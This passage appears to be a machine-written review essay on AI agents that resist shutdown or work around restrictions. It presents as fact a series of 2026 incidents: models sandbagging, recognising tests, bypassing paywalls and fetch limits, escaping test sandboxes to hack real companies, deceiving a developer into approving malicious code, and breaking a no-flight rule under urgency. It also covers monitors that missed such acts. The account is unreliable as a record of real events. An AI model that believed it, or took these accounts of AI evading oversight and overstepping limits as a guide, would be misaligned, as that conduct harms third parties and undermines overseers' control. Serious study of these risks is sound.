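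The measure also has little to do with finishing a task, because nothing interrupts the model's work. A high rate could partly reflect a model arguing for whichever side it is assigned.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, compared models from the same family on 76 written scenarios about shutdown avoidance, self-replication and similar behaviour. Each prompt ended with a sentence or two encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. The table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter versions proposed or endorsed it.

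| Version | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Base (text prediction only) | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

Training after the base stage made the models much more responsive to the prompt in both directions. The gap between Instruct and Thinking in the last column is about one scenario, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few points. In the 4-billion-parameter versions, Thinking had the higher rate under both prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly show what effect reinforcement learning has, and the versions also differ in other parts of their training.

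The OpenAI study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya is better controlled because it follows one model, o3, through reinforcement learning on capabilities. It didn't include a shutdown test. In a scenario where the model could give a safety board false answers about its desire for power, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated, with no significant net change. Another scenario is closer to shutdown because the model learns that a high score could lead developers to remove its capabilities and not deploy it. The rate of deliberate underperformance in that scenario rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent, but only between the end of capabilities training and the released model, so capabilities training alone can't explain the increase.

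The best evidence for a learned drive to finish tasks comes from an experiment by Højmark and colleagues. A late checkpoint of o3 that believed the grader rewards finishing broke its promise far more often than an early checkpoint did. Giving Palisade's task to both checkpoints would test for this drive much more directly.

### Models that recognise a test

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, resisting shutdown more than they would in real use if they take the notice for a puzzle, or less if they take it for a safety test. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's output questioned whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the runs where it received no advance instruction and failed to comply. Among the smaller number of failures after an advance instruction, the share was 89 per cent. In OpenAI's study, the share of runs in which o3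 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during capabilities training, so suspicion of testing may distort results more as training continues.

*ShutdownMod* used two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was about 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks. For the developer sessions it was 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. The low failure rate in those sessions is therefore harder to attribute to models behaving well because they suspected a test, though a model under test may notice things that an outside judge misses. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 transcripts in which a model clearly stated a suspicion of being tested, but couldn't rule out unwritten suspicions.

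A model at work may also learn of a shutdown before anyone asks it to stop. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an internal OpenAI model in this position considered arranging its own restart, then dropped the idea. *ShutdownMod* begins only when the request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Clark expects this kind of influence from an AI when human override would hinder its goals.

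## AI agents that met restrictions during their work

In shutdown tests, researchers obstruct the model on purpose. Agents also meet obstacles in ordinary work, such as a website that charges for its data or a rule that makes the task impossible. The agent can stop and report the problem, or it can look for a way around it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents had kept going, sometimes on systems that belonged to other people.

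### Anthropic's October review

In July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts, the records of what its Claude models do. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the company started with cybersecurity evaluations and then added other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the review found:

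- Claude ran commands on a server without permission. One case involved a university.
- Claude obtained data that a website reserved for people with an access token or people who had paid. One case involved a state agency's database.
- Claude got past limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo writes that the software blocked every case in the report.

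"Most" here means most of the cases that Anthropic found while looking for unintended actions. If Claude met a paywall and reported that it couldn't continue, the run didn't count. Rijo notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs affected. Ten workarounds could come from 20 encounters with a restriction or from 20,000, so the report can't show how often Claude stops when it meets one.

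In a widely reported case on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). As far as the published accounts show, nothing had blocked the model, so this wasn't a workaround. The case shows poor judgement about what a task permits, which the argument about blocked routes doesn't predict.

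### Break-ins during security tests

The more serious incidents happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

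Anthropic analysed these incidents in September. In each one, the model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's.

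These incidents show little about how an agent responds to a working block, because the barrier was missing, but they do show whether it stops when its task leads somewhere it shouldn't go. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task, and that may have contributed to the break-in.

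Anthropic also reran transcripts with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

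These reruns come close to the experiment needed to identify a planned workaround, because they change what a model knows about people's wishes. Given the new clues, Opus 4.7 became more likely to drop the attack, which suggests that it had misjudged what people allowed. An agent that saw people as opponents might have hidden the attack instead. Mythos 5 mostly ignored the same sort of information, which is more worrying but still different from planning against people.

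### When a person is the obstacle

Anthropic found no evidence that models in its four incidents had pursued goals beyond the task, coordinated with one another or tried to evade oversight. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, may be an exception. The institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

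XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model deceived a real software developer during this evaluation and pressured the developer to approve malicious code. Deceiving someone into approving something requires predicting to some extent how they will react, so this looks like a planned workaround. But the model only needed the developer's approval, and the developer had no part in overseeing it. The case therefore shows that a model can plan around a person in its way, but not that it would do the same to the people in charge of it.

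In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Some of its systems had coordinated, concealed information or bypassed restrictions during testing, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI discloses AI models tried to evade restrictions* (2026). Concealment suggests, but doesn't prove, that an agent took account of someone who might be looking. Training can also reinforce concealment by trial and error if hidden behaviour happens to earn more reward.

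### Rules that an agent understands but overrides

Incidents like these differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a restriction. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied this effect in a controlled setting. They took three standard tests for AI agents, covering travel planning, web browsing and software tool use, and added a medical scenario. They then imposed strict rules and wrote requests that conflicted with them. In some scenarios, no plan could satisfy both the user and the rules, so the right response was to refuse and explain why.

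In one example, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying. It searched the rail routes, found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, and tried alternatives, none of which worked. It then wrote that the policy led to failure and that, given the urgency, it must book a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the signs of urgency from the same problem, the agent refused.

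The table shows two measures for each model. The first is the share of applicable rules that the agent followed, averaged over its steps. The second is the share of tasks that the agent either completed, whether or not it broke a rule, or correctly refused as impossible.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
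| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically trade safety for success, but only GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B succeeded more often under pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded less often. The success measure also combines broken rules with justified refusals, so GPT-4o's gain could in principle come partly from refusing more of the impossible tasks, which would be good behaviour.

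They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because stronger models construct more elaborate excuses. Their evidence is a score from 0 to 5 for how far a model's written reasoning acknowledges a rule and then justifies breaking it. Qwen3-8B scored 1.6 and GPT-4o scored 4.6. However, Llama-3-70B scored 3.5 and had by far the smallest drop in rule-following. GPT-4o also assigned the scores, and five models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning ability from that of their other differences.

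When the researchers stated the rules more prominently, the share that GPT-4o followed under pressure fell from 54.5 to 51.1 per cent, while Qwen3-32B's share rose from 32.8 to 40.9 per cent. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting made little difference. The researchers had more success when they shielded the system's planning component from signs of urgency and repeated tool failures. Under pressure, the share of rules Gemini 2.5 Pro followed then rose from 46.8 to 55.8 per cent, though GPT-4o improved by less than two percentage points.

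The effect of urgency may depend on the model. In the office tasks used by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, stressing the importance of success made no difference to the newer models. But both studies found that some agents break a rule once the permitted method fails.

Jiang and Tang distinguish this behaviour from reward hacking, which they say results from a flawed reward and typically occurs without awareness of what people expect. In the Tokyo example, the goal and the rule are both stated correctly, and the agent recognises the rule but treats it as less important than the goal. If the distinction is right, correcting the reward for the task wouldn't be enough, because the task and the rule already match what the designers intend.

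The two problems are harder to separate in practice. Nobody rewards a finished model during such a test, so its tendency to put the goal first must come from earlier training. If that training rewarded completed tasks and seldom rewarded justified refusals, the reward was flawed at that earlier stage. A model can also hack its reward after being told not to, as the coding models did when they kept using exploits that their prompts prohibited. The flight to Tokyo was still on sale, so that test did not show how an agent responds when the booking system itself refuses the sale.

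### What training contributes

Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training data and found no single cause. It found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that the training tasks directly rewarded this habit. However, the growing sensitivity of OpenAI's o3 to its grader suggests that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight.

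Some evidence suggests that changes to training help. When Anthropic added more alignment-focused environments to its reinforcement learning, models showed less biased reasoning on a test they hadn't trained on. The company has also renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that reward bad behaviour. *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026), an article in TIME, describes a study that found a promising way to discourage cheating by changing how models are trained. The penalties in *Countdown-Code* also reduced cheating, even on problems outside the training task. Together, these results suggest that developers can weaken the tendency to cheat without anticipating every workaround.

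Newer models have also done better in simulations of the incidents. In a version of the hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside its stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it's hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

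The improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to recognise tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about which explains the newer models' behaviour. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a similar problem with the benchmarks companies use to measure alignment, since training may simply have taught models to do well on them. Cotra also notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety.

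Developers are also adding new blocks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This is a learned filter like the one in the Atari experiment, and it could have the same weakness if an agent trained against it for long enough. Anthropic also found that monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation led them to judge that nothing real was at stake.

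### How often agents go on

A few of the disclosures give the number of runs examined, but the rates differ too much for a single figure to describe how agents behave. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the UK institute's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The first rate covers several models and many tasks in which going onto the internet would have served no purpose, while the second covers a single model in a hacking exercise with safeguards off.

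One of the higher rates comes from a test by the security company Aikido, based on an incident in which an Australian developer had asked an AI assistant to make a gym booking. Aikido built an imitation booking application with two security flaws and gave the job to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. The assistant exploited a flaw in nine of ten tests, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. With only ten tests, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Aikido also designed the application around the flaws, so the result does not measure how often an ordinary booking would present such an opportunity.

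At the low end, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of completions. A completion is one output from the model, and an agent produces many during a task. If each task took 200 completions and no task contained more than one such incident, 0.01 per cent of completions would correspond to 2 per cent of tasks. Most tasks probably contained no restriction that blocked the agent, so the rate among agents that met one would be higher.

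To measure how agents respond to restrictions, researchers would have to find every run in which an agent met one and count how often it stopped, asked for help or went on. A company with millions of transcripts could do this by searching for restrictions as well as misbehaviour. Until one does, the incidents show that a blocked agent sometimes tries another route to its goal, but only controlled tests such as the office tasks show how much more often agents break rules when the permitted route is closed.

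### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

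The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues had less access than Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators, so their doubts about the safeguards may partly reflect what they couldn't check.

If the risk was low because the models had limited capability, the mild October cases are weak evidence about stronger models. In the shutdown models, an agent that would probably fail to overcome human control has little to gain by trying, whatever its goals. Limited capability may not protect against this for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, this time from their use in automating AI research. But METR thought it plausible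 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
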